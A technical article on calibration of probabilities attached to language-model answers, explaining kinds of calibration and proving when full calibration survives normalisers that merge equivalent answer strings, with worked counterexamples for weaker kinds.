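# Whether calibration survives deterministic post-processing of model outputs

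## What does it mean for generated answers to be calibrated?

The probability attached to a generated answer is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that it agrees with observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the answers given a probability of 70% should be right. A language model asked for the capital of France may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "paris", and it gives each string its own probability. Few users care about the difference, so software often lower-cases the text, extracts the short answer and merges the results into one answer with one probability. This post-processing changes the answers, the probabilities or both, so outputs that were calibrated may no longer be calibrated afterwards.

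The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, reproduce a table that Hallenbeck published in 1920, which groups 123 rain forecasts by the probability they gave. These five rows hold 99 of them:

| Forecast chance of rain | Number of forecasts | Times it rained | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 13 | 8 | 62% |
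| 40–49% | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| 30–39% | 18 | 6 | 33% |
| 20–29% | 31 | 7 | 23% |
| 10–19% | 22 | 4 | 18% |

These forecasts are close to calibrated, though rain came noticeably more often than forecast in the 40–49% row. A calibration error summarizes such gaps in one number. The most common version, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between each row's average forecast and its observed frequency, weighted by the number of forecasts in the row. If every forecast were at the middle of its range, the error for the five rows would be about 0.04.

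A single case cannot show whether a forecaster is calibrated. Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that a forecast of 0.7 is off by 0.3 if the event happens and by 0.7 if it does not, so it always looks wrong. But ten forecasts of 0.7 are perfectly calibrated if the event happens in seven of them.

### Full, classwise and confidence calibration

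A rain forecast covers two outcomes, but a question can have many possible answers. From here on, a forecast means a distribution that gives a probability p(y) to every possible answer y. The confidence is the probability of the answer the system reports, which is usually the most probable one. Let Y be the true answer and ŷ the most probable answer under p.

Full calibration is the most demanding requirement. Among all cases with exactly the same forecast p, the true answers must follow the distribution p:

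Pr(Y = y | p) = p(y), for every answer y.

Statisticians call this auto-calibration. Classwise calibration takes one answer at a time and ignores the rest of the forecast. Among all cases where "Paris" got 30%, "Paris" must be true 30% of the time, however the other 70% was spread:

Pr(Y = y | p(y)) = p(y), for every answer y.

Confidence calibration checks only the top answer:

Pr(Y = ŷ | p(ŷ)) = p(ŷ).

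Full calibration implies both of the other kinds. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) shows with small examples that neither of those two implies the other. In one example, a forecaster always gives three answers the probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, while their true frequencies are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. Confidence calibration holds because the top answer is right 40% of the time, as forecast. The other two probabilities are wrong, and the forecaster reports the first answer as the most likely when the second is.

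More rarely, a forecaster is classwise-calibrated but the probabilities of its top answers are miscalibrated. Silva Filho and colleagues build an example with 40 cases. In 20 of them, the top answer has probability 0.6 and is right the expected 12 times. In the other 20, it has probability 0.4 and is right 7 times instead of 8. The forecaster is still classwise-calibrated because classwise calibration pools every case in which an answer got 0.4, including cases where another answer was on top. This example contradicts Lane's review, which describes classwise calibration as more restrictive than calibration of the top answer.

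A model can satisfy both weaker kinds of calibration without being fully calibrated. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with six equally frequent forecasts over three answers. For the forecast (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) the true frequencies are (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), and for (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) they are (0.0, 0.7, 0.3). Both forecasts give the first answer 10%, but it is true 20% of the time in one case and never in the other, which averages to the forecast 10%. Errors cancel like this across the six forecasts, for each answer separately and for the top answer, yet no forecast matches the true frequencies of all three answers.

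When there are only two possible answers, full and classwise calibration coincide, because one probability fixes the other. Confidence calibration, as the formula above defines it, can still differ from them, although Vaicenavicius and colleagues and Silva Filho and colleagues both state that all three coincide. Suppose a model answers "yes" and "no" equally often, always with 70% confidence, and is right 80% of the time when it answers "yes" and 60% of the time when it answers "no". It is right 70% of the time overall, so its confidence is calibrated even though its forecasts for each answer are not.

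Papers on calibration use terms inconsistently, so it is safer to check the formula than to rely on the name. Resin and colleagues list papers that use "top-label calibration" to mean confidence calibration and another that uses it to mean a stricter condition. One influential paper called confidence calibration "perfect".

Most experiments on language models measure confidence calibration because full calibration is hard to measure in practice. Two questions seldom produce exactly the same forecast over thousands of possible answers, so there are few outcomes to compare each forecast with. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) consider full calibration too strong a property to expect of language models in general, and note that estimating it is computationally intractable when there are many possible answers.

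### From strings to answers

The definitions so far assume a list of possible answers with a probability for each. A language model instead generates text in tokens (words or pieces of words), with a probability for each possible next token given everything before it. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of that text. *Transducing Language Models* (2026) accordingly defines a language model as a probability distribution over strings. "Paris" and "paris" are separate outcomes under that distribution, just as "Paris" and "Lyon" are.

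A normaliser is a fixed function that maps many wordings to one standard form. Nakkiran and colleagues call it a collapsing function. All the strings that it treats as the same answer make up a semantic class. Some normalisers do little more than lower-case text and strip spaces. For trivia questions, Nakkiran and colleagues used a second language model to extract a short answer from full-sentence replies and then judge which short answers meant the same, so that "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" would be in the same class. A normaliser may also be context-dependent, which means that its result depends on the question as well as the text. For example, "Washington" can mean a person or a state, depending on the question.

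Applying a normaliser to a whole distribution gives its pushforward. The rule is to add up the probabilities of all strings that land on the same result. For a question x, a normaliser B and a class k,

q(k | x) = sum of p(z | x) over all strings z with B(x, z) = k.

Suppose the model gives "Paris" 0.30, "It's Paris" 0.20, "paris" 0.10 and "Lyon" 0.40. The normaliser maps the three Paris strings to the class "paris", which receives 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.60, while "Lyon" keeps its 0.40. Merging therefore changes the reported answer from Lyon, the most probable single string, to Paris, and raises the confidence from 0.40 to 0.60. The same sum works for any function from strings to strings, even one unrelated to meaning, and *Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models* (2026) uses it in that general form.

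### Three ways to read a confidence

The sum in the formula includes every string the model could produce, which is too many to list. People therefore obtain a confidence in other ways, and the resulting numbers measure different things.

Token probabilities are the most direct measure of a model's confidence. On a multiple-choice question the answer is a single letter, and the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D, rescaled to sum to one, form a forecast. In free text, token probabilities give the probability of one particular wording, so a correct answer with many natural phrasings gets a low probability for each. Researchers often average over the tokens so that answers don't score lower just for being long, but the average is no longer a probability, and summing it over wordings does not give a pushforward. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) conclude in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived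 Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* that in free text such scores reflect how fluent the text is more than how likely it is to be true.

The score also depends heavily on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the prompt under which they measured its token probabilities, across five open models and four question sets. The average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

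Repeated sampling comes closer to the pushforward. One asks the same question many times, normalises each reply and takes the share of the most frequent class as the confidence. This share is only an estimate, and Resin and colleagues prove that a finite sample is not fully calibrated even when it comes from exactly the right distribution. For example, suppose that on some set of questions the model gives one answer 70% of the time, and that answer is correct 70% of the time. In about 3 of every 100 such cases, ten samples will all agree on that answer, so the confidence will be 100% although the answer still has a 70% chance of being right. Terranova and colleagues used ten samples per question, and Nakkiran and colleagues used fifty.

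The third way is to ask the model for its confidence. It writes "82%" after its answer, or hedges with "probably", which someone must then translate into a number. A stated number is generated text, and it shows habits of writing. Terranova and colleagues saw models favour multiples of five. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, warn that the number may reflect a learned style of communication instead of the model's actual uncertainty. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) offers a partial remedy for the coarseness of stated numbers, which is to average over alternative digits using the probabilities the model gave them, producing a continuous value.

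The pushforward can be applied to a stated distribution over answers, but not to a single stated probability, which covers only one answer and leaves no other probabilities to add. Wang and Zhang describe a method in which the model lists several candidate answers and a "none of the above", with probabilities that sum to one. A normaliser can then merge two candidates on that list by adding their probabilities.

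### Three operations that look alike

"Post-processing" can refer to three different operations, and whether calibration survives has a different answer for each.

One is matched merging, where the same normaliser runs on the model's answers and on the reference answer, and the probabilities of merged strings add up as in the pushforward. If the function depends on the answer text alone, full calibration always survives, by a short theorem, but classwise and confidence calibration can fail. Merging is unmatched if, for example, software lower-cases the model's answers but compares them with the raw reference "Paris". Every "paris" then counts as an error, whatever its confidence. Grading rules have a sizeable effect in practice. When Kim and Kang replaced a lenient string comparison with exact matching, accuracy fell by 0.106 on average, with the answers and their confidences unchanged.

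Another case is when a program rewrites the text but keeps the original confidence. The code may be identical to that of a merge. In the example above, software could take the string "Paris" at 0.30, lower-case it and display "paris, 30%". If the merged forecast of 60% is calibrated, the displayed number is thirty points too low. The number can also end up too high if the rewrite changes what the answer claims. If "Between 1910 and 1915" is right 80% of the time, it will be right less often once a program shortens it to "1912". The old number remains correct only if, among the answers that carry it, the new text is right as often as the old.

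If we show the model the rewritten answer and ask for a new confidence, the wording affects that number too. On trivia questions with several accepted spellings, Kim and Kang found that stated confidence was 0.114 higher on average when they supplied the reference spelling instead of the first listed alternative, although both were correct.

The last operation adjusts the number and leaves the text unchanged. Rounding does this, and so does recalibration, which fits a function to labelled examples so that probabilities match frequencies. If the numbers were already calibrated, a one-to-one adjustment makes every number it changes inaccurate, because answers at 70% are still right 70% of the time after the displayed number becomes 80%. If the numbers were not calibrated, an adjustment may correct them, but the choice of function still matters. Silva Filho and colleagues note that the popular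 logistic curve will make an already calibrated classifier less calibrated, whereas the more flexible beta curve can keep the original numbers.

### Calibrated on what, and how useful?

Calibration is a property of a model on a particular set of questions. Suppose a model reports 70% confidence on every question and gets 90% of geography questions and 50% of chemistry questions right. It is calibrated on an even mix of the two subjects, but not on either one alone. Language can matter as much as subject. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compares seven models on a multiple-choice test in English and in African languages. Stated confidence and token probability had about the same calibration error in English, but in the African languages the error was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability.

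A calibrated forecast can also be nearly useless. Vaicenavicius and colleagues point out that a classifier is perfectly calibrated if it ignores its input and always predicts the overall frequencies. Silva Filho and colleagues use the Brier score, the squared distance between forecast and outcome, to separate calibration from usefulness. In a ten-case example, the average score is 0.71, of which 0.52 comes from giving the same forecast to cases that turned out differently and 0.19 comes from miscalibration, the only part that recalibration can remove.

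Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) warn in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* that when a model's confidences cluster near its average accuracy, the measured calibration error is low even though the confidences no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones. A normaliser can produce the extreme case by itself if it maps every possible string, including the reference, to one class. Every answer then has 100% confidence and counts as correct.

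## When does calibration survive a fixed transformation?

Full calibration survives every fixed function of the answer, as long as the same function is applied to the model's answers and the true answer. The function can lower-case text, extract a year, merge synonyms or even keep only the first letter. But full calibration can fail when the function also depends on the question, unless the forecast determines everything about the question that the function uses. Many normalisers for language models depend on the question.

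### The theorem and its proof

Let f be the function and q the pushforward of the forecast p, so that q(k) is the sum of p(y) over all answers y with f(y) = k. The theorem is that if p is fully calibrated for the true answer Y, then q is fully calibrated for f(Y):

Pr(f(Y) = k | q) = q(k), for every result k.

To prove it, start with cases that share exactly the same forecast p. The result is k whenever the true answer is one of those that f maps to k. Only one answer can be the true one, so the probabilities add up:

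Pr(f(Y) = k | p) = sum of Pr(Y = y | p) over all y with f(y) = k.

Under full calibration, each true frequency Pr(Y = y | p) equals the forecast probability p(y), so the sum equals q(k) by definition. The result k therefore occurs with frequency q(k) among cases with the same original forecast.

This is not quite the claim, because several original forecasts can have the same pushforward, and a user who sees only q cannot tell them apart. The tower rule of conditional expectation closes the gap. According to this rule, the frequency of an event in a pool of cases is the weighted average of its frequencies in the parts of the pool. The pool here consists of all cases with pushforward q, and each part consists of the cases with one original forecast p. The result k has frequency q(k) in every part, so it has frequency q(k) in the pool:

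Pr(f(Y) = k | q) = E[Pr(f(Y) = k | p) | q] = E[q(k) | q] = q(k).

For example, suppose a model answers 300 questions about French cities. The true answer to each is the string in the answer key, which an annotator may have typed with or without a capital letter. The model gives "Paris", "paris" and "Lyon" the probabilities (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) on 100 questions and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) on the other 200. If it is fully calibrated, the answer key looks like this:

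| Forecast | Questions | "Paris" in key | "paris" in key | "Lyon" in key | Either spelling of Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) | 100 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 70 |
| (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | 200 | 60 | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| Both | 300 | 110 | 100 | 90 | 210 |

Lower-casing turns both forecasts into (0.7, 0.3). Of the 300 questions that now share this forecast, 210 have Paris as the answer, which is 70%. The mix of 100 and 200 questions doesn't affect this result, because the frequency is 70% in each row.

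The proof does not depend on what the answers mean, so merging Paris with Lyon would preserve calibration too. It also applies to a chain of processing steps, such as lower-casing a reply, extracting the short answer and then merging synonyms, because together the steps are one function from strings to classes. Full calibration implies confidence calibration, so the confidence in the most probable merged class is also calibrated.

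### Functions that depend on the forecast

Vaicenavicius and colleagues describe a more general version, which they use to check one aspect of a model's calibration at a time. Their function, which they call a calibration lens, has the form f(y, p), so it can depend on the forecast p as well as the answer y. The new forecast is the distribution of f(y, p) when y is drawn from p. If the original model is fully calibrated, so is the new forecast. The proof barely changes, because the lens is a fixed function of the answer among cases with the same forecast p.

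Merging is the simplest lens because it divides the possible answers into fixed groups, regardless of the forecast. Vaicenavicius and colleagues merged the ten classes of an image data set into three groups, which let them plot the calibration errors in two dimensions. Another lens returns 1 if the true answer is the most probable one under p, and 0 otherwise. The forecast probability of 1 is then the model's confidence, so full calibration implies confidence calibration. This lens has to depend on the forecast because the top answer differs from case to case. A normaliser can also depend on the forecast, for example by keeping the three most probable answers and merging all the others into "other".

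Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, proved a version of the theorem above for a series of forecasts, such as daily weather forecasts. They assume that each forecast is calibrated even given all the earlier forecasts and outcomes. If one transforms every forecast and outcome with the same function, which may again depend on the forecast, the new series has the same property. Their function returns a number, but the result still applies to text because one can number the classes. For a single forecast, the result reduces to the earlier theorem.

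Wilkinson and Ferro built on *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions* (Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle, 2023), which uses the implication in reverse to test calibration. A joint forecast of several economic variables is hard to check directly, so Knüppel and colleagues reduce each forecast and outcome to one number and test whether the forecasts for that number are calibrated. If they are not, the joint forecasts cannot be fully calibrated either. In one simulation, the forecast variance was half the true variance. Knüppel and colleagues reduced each outcome to its log score, which is higher when the forecast gave the outcome a lower probability density. Over 1,000 outcomes, the average log score was clearly higher than the forecasts implied, which revealed the error.

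The same test works for language models. If a model's probabilities are miscalibrated after its outputs are lower-cased, its distribution over raw strings was not fully calibrated. Good calibration after lower-casing proves much less, because the distribution over raw strings could still be miscalibrated.

### Approximate calibration

Real models are at best approximately calibrated, so it matters whether a function can turn a small error into a large one. That depends on how one measures the error. The average error cannot grow under total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, or equivalently the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to the same set of answers.

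For each forecast p, let r be the true distribution of answers among the cases with that forecast. The miscalibration at p is the total variation distance between r and p, and averaging it over all cases gives the miscalibration of the model. The bound is

average distance after applying f ≤ average distance before applying f.

The proof follows that of the theorem. We first take the cases that share a forecast p. Every set of merged results corresponds to a set of original answers, so merging can only reduce the number of sets to compare, and the largest gap between a set's forecast probability and its true frequency cannot increase. Suppose the forecast for "Paris", "paris" and "Lyon" is (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and the true frequencies are (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The largest gap is 0.1 before lower-casing and zero afterwards, because the model was wrong only about capitalization. If the true frequencies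 are instead (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), the model has underestimated Lyon, and the largest gap is 0.1 both before and after.

Next, we pool the original forecasts that have become identical. The true distribution in the pool is an average of the true distributions in its parts. Because total variation distance is convex, the distance between averages is at most the average of the distances, and it can be smaller because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the forecasts (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) are equally common, where the first two entries are the probabilities of two spellings of Paris. Suppose also that Paris, in either spelling, is right 80% of the time for one forecast and 60% for the other. After merging, both forecasts give Paris 70%, so each is off by ten points. But Paris is right 70% of the time in the pool, so the measured error is zero.

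Vaicenavicius and colleagues use the same convexity argument, Jensen's inequality, to show that sorting forecasts into fixed bins can hide miscalibration. With unlimited data, the binned estimate is at most the true error. The argument also implies that merging forecasts cannot increase the worst error for any single forecast, because an average is never larger than the largest value in it.

The bound does not hold for every measure of error. For example, if the forecast is again (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and the true frequencies are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the squared distance is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.06. Merging the two spellings gives a forecast of (0.7, 0.3) and true frequencies of (0.9, 0.1), and the squared distance rises to 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. Merging can therefore worsen calibration as measured by squared error, even though the total variation distance stays at 0.2.

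The bound limits the average error in confidence. When there are only two outcomes, the top answer being right or wrong, the total variation distance is the gap between confidence and accuracy. The average gap after merging is therefore no larger than the average error of the whole forecast before merging. For example, if the forecast over strings is off by 0.03 on average, the confidence in the merged answer is off by at most 0.03 on average.

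### Can anyone check the assumption?

This bound requires the error of the whole forecast, and a low confidence error is no substitute. Gruber and Buettner (2022) prove in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* that, for any model that can produce every possible forecast, there are data on which the usual classwise and confidence errors are all zero while the error of the whole forecast is at least the square root of 0.99 − 1/n, where n is the number of classes. For ten classes, this minimum is 0.94, measured as a root-mean-square distance that cannot exceed about 1.41. Because this is an existence proof, it does not imply that the gap is this large on ordinary data, but it rules out any useful general bound based on confidence alone.

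Estimating the error of the whole forecast is difficult even with ten classes. Vaicenavicius and colleagues used equally sized bins to estimate the total variation error of LeNet, a small image classifier, and got 0.219 for whole forecasts and 0.007 for the top class. A perfectly calibrated model with similar forecasts would have scored about 0.215 for whole forecasts under the same procedure, so nearly all of the apparent error came from having too few images in each bin. When they adapted the bins to the data, the estimate for whole forecasts fell to 0.027, against about 0.023 for a perfectly calibrated model.

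Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024) prove in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* that distinguishing a perfectly calibrated model from one that is far from calibrated takes a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of classes. When each possible string is a class, a language model has too many classes for testing alone to confirm full calibration. The theorem that full calibration survives a fixed transformation is therefore more useful for explaining what follows from full calibration than for certifying a particular model.

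A weaker assumption is enough if the function has only two possible results. Such a function indicates whether the answer belongs to some set, for example whether a picture shows an animal, and its forecast is the sum of the probabilities in that set. Gopalan and colleagues define projected smooth calibration, which ensures that for every set of classes this sum is close to the prediction of some perfectly calibrated yes-or-no forecaster. For a fixed error tolerance, the number of examples needed to test this property grows only polynomially with the number of classes. If only sets of limited size matter, the number of examples depends on that size instead of the total number of classes. Limiting the size would suit semantic classes with few wordings, but a sentence-length answer can have a great many.

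The weaker property also does not guarantee that calibrated forecasters for different questions are consistent with each other. There may be no single distribution over the original classes that produces both the forecaster for "is it an animal?" and the one for "is it a pet?" Full calibration avoids this problem because one distribution over the answers is correct for every function at once.

### What a merged forecast cannot show

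Lower-casing makes the forecasts (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) identical, and few users will need the distinction it removes. Other merges discard information that someone needs. Vaicenavicius and colleagues compare two forecasts for a camera image. Both give 90% to "no creature", but one gives the remaining 10% to "person" and the other to "animal". A self-driving car might have to act differently in the two cases. Merging "person" and "animal" into "creature" would make the forecasts identical, and they would still be calibrated if they were calibrated before.

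The loss of detail is also why the converse of the theorem is false. A normaliser that maps every string to one class produces a perfectly calibrated forecast however bad the original was. Less extreme functions can also hide errors. For example, a model that gives "Paris" 50% and "paris" 20%, when the true frequencies are 20% and 50%, has a serious error over strings but none after lower-casing, because the forecast and true frequencies both total 70%.

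A model can be miscalibrated even if every possible merge of its answers gives calibrated forecasts. In Vaicenavicius and colleagues' example with six forecasts over three answers, merging any two answers gives a calibrated forecast, because it leaves a single answer against the rest, and each answer's probability is calibrated when taken alone. Yet all six original forecasts are wrong, each by a total variation distance of 0.1. Full calibration of the result guarantees full calibration of the original only if the function is one-to-one, such as one that translates each class name into French.

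### When the function depends on the question

Multiple-choice tests are a simple case where the theorem does not apply. Suppose a test has 200 questions, each with the options "yes" and "no", and "yes" is option A in half of them and option B in the other half. "Yes" is right 70% of the time in either position. A model ignores the text and always assigns each letter a probability of 50%.

| Position of "yes" | Questions | A is right | B is right | "Yes" is right |
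|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| Option B | 100 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Both | 200 | 100 | 100 | 140 |

The model is fully calibrated on letters because it always forecasts (0.5, 0.5) and each letter is right on exactly 100 of the 200 questions. Software then replaces each letter with the text of the option. The forecast for "yes" is 50% on every question, but "yes" is right 70% of the time. The total variation error rises from zero to 0.2, even though the software added up the probabilities correctly and made the same replacement in the answer key.

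The proof fails at the step that adds up the probabilities of all answers that map to the same result. The letter that means "yes" is A in half the questions and B in the rest, so no single set of letters maps to "yes". Full calibration ensures that A is right 50% of the time across all questions with this forecast, but it doesn't ensure this for just the questions where A means "yes", and A is right 70% of the time on those.

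The error can be much larger than in this example. Suppose each question has four options in random order, and the right one always has the same text, such as "all of the above". A model that gives each letter 25% is calibrated on letters, even if its answers don't depend on the questions, because shuffling makes every letter right equally often. After the mapping, it gives 25% to a text that is right every time, so shuffling the options does not prevent the problem.

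The mapping can also make miscalibrated forecasts calibrated by accident. If the test's author makes option A right 70% of the time, whatever its text, the 50% forecasts for the letters are miscalibrated. But "yes" is right in 70 of the 100 questions where it is option A and in 30 of the 100 where it is option B. That is 50% overall, so the forecasts for "yes" and "no" are calibrated.

Free text raises the same issue, because the meaning of an answer such as "the second one" or "both" depends on the question. Nakkiran and colleagues' collapsing function takes the question as well as the answer as input, so in general it is a context-dependent normaliser. They treat calibration as a separate property for each such function and note that a model may be calibrated for some functions and not for others. In their setting, the preservation theorem needs a further assumption to extend calibration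 from strings to classes.

A normaliser that depends on the question can still be a calibration lens if the forecast determines the relevant part of the question. Suppose the model gave (0.7, 0.3) whenever "yes" was option A and (0.3, 0.7) whenever it was option B. The forecast would then determine the position of "yes", so the mapping from letters to text would be a calibration lens. If a model never gives the same forecast for two different questions, the forecast identifies the question, and every normaliser is a lens.

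This extreme case may make the theorem apply to long free-text answers, where exact repeats of a forecast are rare, but it also makes full calibration a much stronger assumption. If every question has its own forecast, a fully calibrated model must give the true distribution of answers for every question. When the answer key always has the same string for a question, the model must assign that string a probability of 100%, so it would make no mistakes and users would hardly need its probabilities.

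### Two additional assumptions that restore the guarantee

One solution is to assume that the forecast equals the true distribution of answers given the question x:

Pr(Y = y | x) = p(y), for every answer y.

The proof then conditions on the question instead of the forecast. Fixing the question also fixes the normaliser, and the probabilities of the answers in each class add up correctly. The tower rule then gives calibration across cases with the same transformed forecast. If the position of "yes" were part of the question, the assumption would rule out the 50% forecasts in the test above. The model would have to give "yes" 70% on average in each position, and more or less on particular questions whose content made "yes" more or less likely.

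Tsyplakov (2015), in *Theoretical Guidelines for a Partially Informed Forecast Examiner*, defines a forecast as ideally calibrated relative to some stated information if it equals the distribution of the outcome given that information. The information can be less than the whole question, since Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove that a model is fully calibrated if it reports the true distribution of answers given some summary of the input, however crude.

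Whether calibration survives a context-dependent normaliser depends on the choice of summary. Someone who knows only the position of "yes" would forecast (0.7, 0.3) or (0.3, 0.7) for the letters, and both forecasts become 70% for "yes". The 50% forecasts are also ideal for someone who knows nothing about the question, but they lose calibration after normalisation because the normaliser uses information that this forecaster lacks. Calibration therefore survives if the forecast is ideal relative to information that includes how the normaliser will treat each possible answer, even if the forecaster lacks other information about the question.

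The other solution keeps the idea of grouping cases by forecast, but divides the questions first. Put two questions in the same group if the normaliser treats every possible answer in the same way for both. In the yes-or-no test there are two groups, one for each position of "yes". Then assume that the forecast is fully calibrated within every group:

Pr(Y = y | p, group) = p(y), for every answer y.

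The normaliser is a fixed function within each group, so the theorem applies to each group separately. By the tower rule, the merged forecast is then calibrated across the pooled groups. The model with 50% forecasts fails the condition of calibration within each group, because A is right 70% of the time in one group and 30% in the other.

Tsyplakov calls this property conditional auto-calibration and developed it for people who check forecasts without knowing everything the forecaster knew. For example, an outsider examining a central bank's inflation forecasts has the forecasts and the published statistics but not the bank's internal data. Tsyplakov argues that the outsider should check whether a forecast is correct given the outsider's own information and the forecast itself. A user who applies a context-dependent normaliser can make the same check, with the question as the extra information.

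Tsyplakov also connects the two solutions by proving that a forecast that is ideal relative to some information is calibrated given any part of it. For instance, a model that is calibrated given the exact order of four options is also calibrated given only the position of "all of the above". A model that is calibrated for a detailed grouping of questions is therefore calibrated for every coarser one.

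In computer science, multicalibration means calibration within every group in a chosen collection, where the groups may overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced it out of concern for fairness. In the paper's example, an outcome is certain for half the population and impossible for the other half. A forecast of 50% for everyone is calibrated overall, but it is wrong about every individual and treats two different groups alike. The original definition covers yes-or-no outcomes and allows a small error, whereas preserving a whole forecast under an arbitrary normaliser requires full calibration in each group.

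No requirement on forecasts and answers alone can replace this condition. Resin and colleagues describe full calibration as the strongest kind of calibration definable from the forecast and the outcome, and multicalibration as a stronger kind that also uses other facts about each case. In the yes-or-no test, the forecasts agree perfectly with the correct letters, and the error shows up only when the position of "yes" is taken into account.

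Recent work on language models suggests that averages do hide errors of this size. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) estimates how likely Qwen3-8B's answers are to be correct and calibrates those estimates within each topic. Among computer-security answers with a confidence between 70% and 80%, the average confidence was 76.1% and the accuracy was 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, and 90.6% otherwise, although average confidence was about 76% in both groups. These groups come from the model's reasoning and not from a normaliser, so the experiment does not measure damage from post-processing. But it shows that confidence can look accurate within a topic and still be wrong by about 15 to 25 points in easily identified groups.

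The main difficulty with multicalibration is the number of groups. Two options can be ordered in two ways, but four can be ordered in 24, and a free-text normaliser may treat almost every question differently. Each group then contains too few questions to check calibration within it. Fedorova and colleagues point out that if every possible input forms its own group, a multicalibrated predictor must give the true probability for each input. This is as demanding as making an ideal forecast from the whole question.

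The total variation bound also holds here if we measure the original error within each group. For the yes-or-no test, the forecast of 50% is off by 0.2 in each group, so the error after mapping letters to text can be at most 0.2, and it is exactly 0.2. The original error over all 200 questions together is zero, which does not bound the error after the mapping.

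## Why can merging equivalent answers break weaker kinds of calibration?

Full calibration survives any fixed merger because it requires all the probabilities in a forecast to be right at the same time. Weaker kinds leave some of those probabilities unconstrained, and a merger can add them up. This matters in practice because most experiments on language models measure only confidence calibration. In all the examples below, the normaliser processes the answer key and the model's answers in the same way, so inconsistent grading does not cause the failures.

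### Confidence calibration

Suppose a model gives the same forecast on every question in some set: "NYC" 0.5, "New York City" 0.3 and "Boston" 0.2. Its confidence in its top answer is calibrated if the answer key has "NYC" on half of the questions. Merging the two names for New York gives a forecast of 80%. If the other half of the answers are all "Boston", New York is right 50% of the time, and the merged forecast is 30 points too high. If they are all "New York City", New York is right every time, and the merged forecast is 20 points too low.

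If the top string has confidence c and is right with frequency c, its merged class can be right with any frequency from c to 1. Merging is therefore nearly harmless for very confident answers. If the top string has 95% confidence, the merged confidence and the true frequency both lie between 95% and 100%, so they differ by at most five points.

Some methods leave every probability except the top answer's arbitrary by design. *Class-wise and reduced calibration methods* (Panchenko, Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado, 2022) describes one that corrects the top answer's probability and divides the remainder equally among the other answers. The result can have excellent confidence calibration. But if there are 1,001 possible answers and the top one, "NYC", gets 0.5, "New York City" could fall from 0.3 to 0.0005. Merging them would then give only 0.5005, even if the two names together were right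 80% of the time.

If "NYC" and "New York City" tie at 0.4, a program that picks one arbitrarily reports it at 40%, and confidence calibration applies only to that answer. Resin and colleagues instead define confidence calibration so that tied answers count together, which means one of the two must be right 80% of the time. Under their definition, merging these two names is safe.

### Top-label calibration

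The limits above assume that the confidence is right for a single forecast on its own. Confidence calibration does not guarantee even this, because it pools all answers that have the same confidence. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) gives an example with two diseases. A model tells half of the patients that they have disease 1 and the other half disease 2, always with 60% confidence. It is right for 20% of the first group and 100% of the second. Its overall accuracy is 60%, so it is confidence-calibrated, even though 60% is the wrong confidence for both groups.

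Gupta and Ramdas therefore propose top-label calibration, which also takes into account which answer the model reported:

Pr(Y = ŷ | ŷ, p(ŷ)) = p(ŷ).

Top-label calibration requires that, among patients whom the model diagnoses with disease 1 at 60% confidence, 60% have disease 1. In the example, the average gap between confidence and accuracy is zero under confidence calibration and 0.4 under top-label calibration. The top-label gap is always at least as large, because measuring each answer separately keeps overconfidence in one answer from cancelling underconfidence in another.

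Merging can separate pooled answers in the same way. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.6 on half of its questions and is always right. On the other half, it gives "NYC" 0.6, "New York City" 0.1 and "Boston" 0.3, and "NYC" is right 20% of the time. Across both halves, answers with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time, so they are calibrated. Once a normaliser merges the two names for New York, those answers move to 70%. Only the Paris answers remain at 60%, and they are right 100% of the time, so their confidence level is no longer calibrated even though the merger didn't change their probabilities.

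Top-label calibration rules out this example, because "Paris" at 60% confidence would have to be right 60% of the time. But it still allows the first example, in which the model always gives "NYC" 0.5. The two kinds of calibration are the same there because the model has only one top answer and one confidence, so the merged forecast can still be wrong by thirty percentage points.

Gupta and Ramdas found a milder version of the disease example in ResNet-50, an image classifier, on a data set with ten classes. Among images with a confidence between 50% and 60%, the average confidence was 54.5%, close to the accuracy on those images. But the accuracy was about 20% when the classifier predicted one class and about 90% when it predicted another. Few images were in this range, since nearly 92% had a confidence above 90%. Still, across four classifiers, the top-label error was often two to three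 times the confidence error.

### When the top answer changes

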